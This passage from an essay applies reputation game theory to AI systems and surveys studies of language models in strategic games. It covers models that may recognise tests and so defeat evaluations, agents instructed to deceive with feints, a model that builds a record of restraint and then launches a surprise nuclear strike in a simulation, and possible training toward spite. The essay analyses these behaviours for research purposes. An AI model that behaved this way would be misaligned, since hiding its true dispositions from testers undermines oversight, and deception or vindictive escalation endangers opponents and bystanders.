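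If each copy instead cares only about its own row, the first copy has no reason to fight in its last market. There is about a 97.5 per cent chance that a rational first copy will have accommodated an entrant by the end of its row, in which case the other nine copies earn nothing. A shared disposition is therefore an advantage only if the copies also protect one another's reputation.

A tester with a private copy of an AI incumbent can also start it in the last market, tell it that no entrants will follow, and see whether it fights. Only in that market are rational and vindictive incumbents certain to respond differently. The test is impossible with a single human incumbent, who reaches the last market too late for the answer to help any entrant. However, a rational copy may suspect a test, or realise that other copies still have markets to defend, and it would then fight just as a vindictive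 one would.

Testing more copies of a model doesn't help if the model recognises the test, because most of its copies will probably recognise it too. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is enough to catch quite rare behaviour, but if a model recognises the simulation, the runs can all give the same wrong answer. In Dilmé and Kolb's game, by contrast, each report is new evidence.

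Copies of the same model may also behave differently when different firms use them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied models that set prices for competing sellers. It found that the outcome depended on the model and its instructions, but also on how the software presented the history and available actions, the model's memory, its access to rivals' prices, and which opponents it faced. An entrant who has seen a model fight entry for one firm should therefore be cautious about predicting what it will do for another.

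### Updates that change the type

An AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name, but the new model may cooperate much more or less than the old one. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, including several versions of the prisoners' dilemma. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash, two generations later, cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

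Size also makes a difference, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic's four leading models varied much less, cooperating between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. The behaviour of a developer's past models therefore seems to be a better guide to its next model for some developers than for others.

Suppose everyone in the running example knows that an update halfway through the 20 markets will redraw the incumbent's type from a prior of 0.1. A fight before the update can't protect any market after it, so each half becomes a separate game of ten markets with the last three open to entry. A rational incumbent expects 10.5 from each half, or 21 in all, compared with 25.5 without the update.

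If the entrants don't know about the update, they will judge the new model by the old one's record. They may stay away from a system that would now give way, or challenge one that is now ready to fight. The possibility of unannounced replacement can also sustain a reputation, as it did in the models of changing ownership.

An inspection method that works on one version of a model may work less well on the next, so it needs checking again after each update. Reading a model's reasoning, for example, revealed more about Sol than it does about Astra.

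### Language models that read each other's programs

A language model can also write a short program to play for it, which other players can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. Using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoners' dilemma, they asked each model whether a given program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

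The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified programs correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. When they also scrambled all the other names in the code, its accuracy was 84.2 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

Reading a program that accurately is impressive, but it would not end a bluff. If the public test in the inspection example, with a prior of 0.01, wrongly classified 12 per cent of each type, a rational incumbent would still expect about 17.6, compared with 21 without any test. A more careful inspector would run the program, as the researchers did to find the right answers.

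Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each side submitted a program that received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each side could then study the other's last program before writing its next one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

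The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit opponents, and used feints, but did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code at the first stage. After that, the agents mostly adjusted their strategies between stages, so earlier play partly replaced the code as their source of information.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the prisoners' dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. Code that everyone can read therefore did not guarantee honesty. The experiments had only two players at a time, with complete access to each other's code, and rivals in a real market seldom have such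 access.

### Entry, punishment and the last round

No published study appears to have had language models play the chain-store game itself, with a row of entrants and an incumbent who might be vindictive. The closest experiment, in *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), gave four now long-outdated models a single market with one entrant, much like the last of Selten's towns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1 reached entry and accommodation in all ten trials, and GPT-4o did so in four. That was the rational outcome, since fighting in a single market gains the incumbent nothing. With no later entrants, the experiment could not show whether the models would fight to deter them.

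Repeated games come nearer to that question. In Affonso's ten-round prisoners' dilemmas, the models knew which round was the last. Three patterns stood out:

| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Close to 100% in round 1, then declining | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% throughout | Below 3% |

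Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a rational player who imitates a cooperative one for as long as doing so benefits it. Claude Opus 4.6 often behaved like a player who really is cooperative, although Affonso could not rule out that it didn't reason backward from the last round. GPT-5 Nano's play is consistent with Selten's backward induction, but also with treating every round as the only one.

Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as a reputation equilibrium. It fits only loosely, because in equilibrium cooperation should start to break down before the last round, once each side expects the other to stop. Stopping abruptly in round 10 is closer to the crude rule that many of Tingley and Walter's subjects followed. The leading models also played only once in each condition, and their opponents used fixed strategies, so they never had to predict an opponent as sophisticated as themselves.

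The Gemini 3 models hardly ever forgave a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. In the prisoners' dilemma, defecting also earns more in the current round, so this apparently vindictive behaviour is little evidence of whether Gemini would punish when doing so lowered its own current payoff, as it does for a chain-store incumbent.

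Results like these depend on what the experimenters tell the models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models playing a 15-round prisoners' dilemma cooperated about nine times in ten, right up to the end. An earlier version of the paper compared this with backward induction, which predicts no cooperation. The revised version corrects the comparison, because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

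Costly punishment comes closest to fighting an entrant. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players could pay to punish each other after contributing to a common fund. The chance to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people play this game, but contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when the models played.

The models also punished the wrong players. The amount of punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next, so there was little sign of revenge. Other players can't learn to avoid punishment that depends so little on what they did.

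*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a similar game but let the models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Its main finding was that reasoning models tend to free-ride, taking from the common fund without contributing. A player who punishes a free-rider gives up some of their own payoff while everyone benefits, so a selfish player would rather leave it to others. The chain-store incumbent doesn't have this problem because it keeps most of the benefit of fighting.

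### Nuclear threats between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only that model was told.

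Threats mostly failed. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. The threats that worked came from players who had already shown they would carry them out, much as entrants in Tingley and Walter's experiment avoided defenders who had fought. No model made even a symbolic concession, although the rules allowed eight ways to concede.

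Like the field evidence, the 25 per cent figure understates deterrence because it leaves out moves that a player never made for fear of the response. Payne's games also resemble the war of attrition more than the chain-store game, since both sides had a reputation to protect and neither faced a series of new challengers.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint rather than toughness. It usually said it would hold back and then did, and its opponents escalated because they believed it. It lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint. A model's record can therefore mislead opponents even when nobody has updated the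 model.

Gemini, by contrast, wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Its moves matched its announcements only half the time, compared with about three-quarters for the other two models. It won four of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won eight, so a reputation for irrationality was not an advantage in this small sample. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of Gemini's unpredictability may have come from the role.

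Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up conflict, because two copies of Claude that took each other's threats seriously went nuclear by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. The evidence is thin. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini did not find each other credible and went nuclear on turn 1. Each pair played only one game, and not all in the same scenario.

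### Should anyone build a vindictive AI?

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define *spite* as wanting to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They worry that spiteful AI systems could turn a dispute into a catastrophe, and propose work to make such systems less likely, though they acknowledge that this work might fail or do harm.

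Training could make a model vindictive without anyone intending it, because models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of revenge. Training that rewards results could also favour vindictiveness, for the same reason evolution can, if a model's opponents can recognise its type. Better inspection might then encourage vindictiveness, because it would let a vindictive system get the full benefit of being feared. It is not yet known whether real training works this way.

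The best argument for building a readiness to punish into an AI is what happened to GPT-5.2 when its opponents knew it would hold back. An incumbent known to be vindictive never has to fight. An AI that negotiates or guards something for its owner will meet people and programs that look for a reluctance to punish.

That argument assumes that nobody enters by mistake and that only one side is committed. An accidental entry sets off a fight that helps no one, and a badly chosen trigger would cause the same mistake in every copy of a system. Two systems that both refuse to yield can destroy whatever they are fighting over. The argument also considers only the incumbent and the entrants, but bystanders to a conflict between powerful AI systems could suffer the most.

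Spite may also bring other traits with it. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites Moshagen and colleagues, who found that traits such as spite, sadism and psychopathy tend to occur together in people. The reasons may be specific to human evolution. But Affonso mentions evidence that training a language model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that a taste for revenge meant to protect certain markets would affect a model's behavior only in those markets.

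A rule that binds an incumbent to fight deters entrants just as well as spite does. A developer could write such a rule to apply only to deliberate intrusions, respond proportionately, and stop once the intruder withdraws. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to this kind of conditional punishment in the prisoners' dilemma, where it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after a defection. The difficulty is proving to rivals that the rule will hold when fighting is worse for the incumbent than giving way. This is easier to prove for a short program than for a large model.

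If spiteful systems were rarer, the harm they cause directly would fall roughly in proportion to their number. The harm from systems that only imitate them would fall much less, because even a tiny share of vindictive systems can keep a bluff credible.
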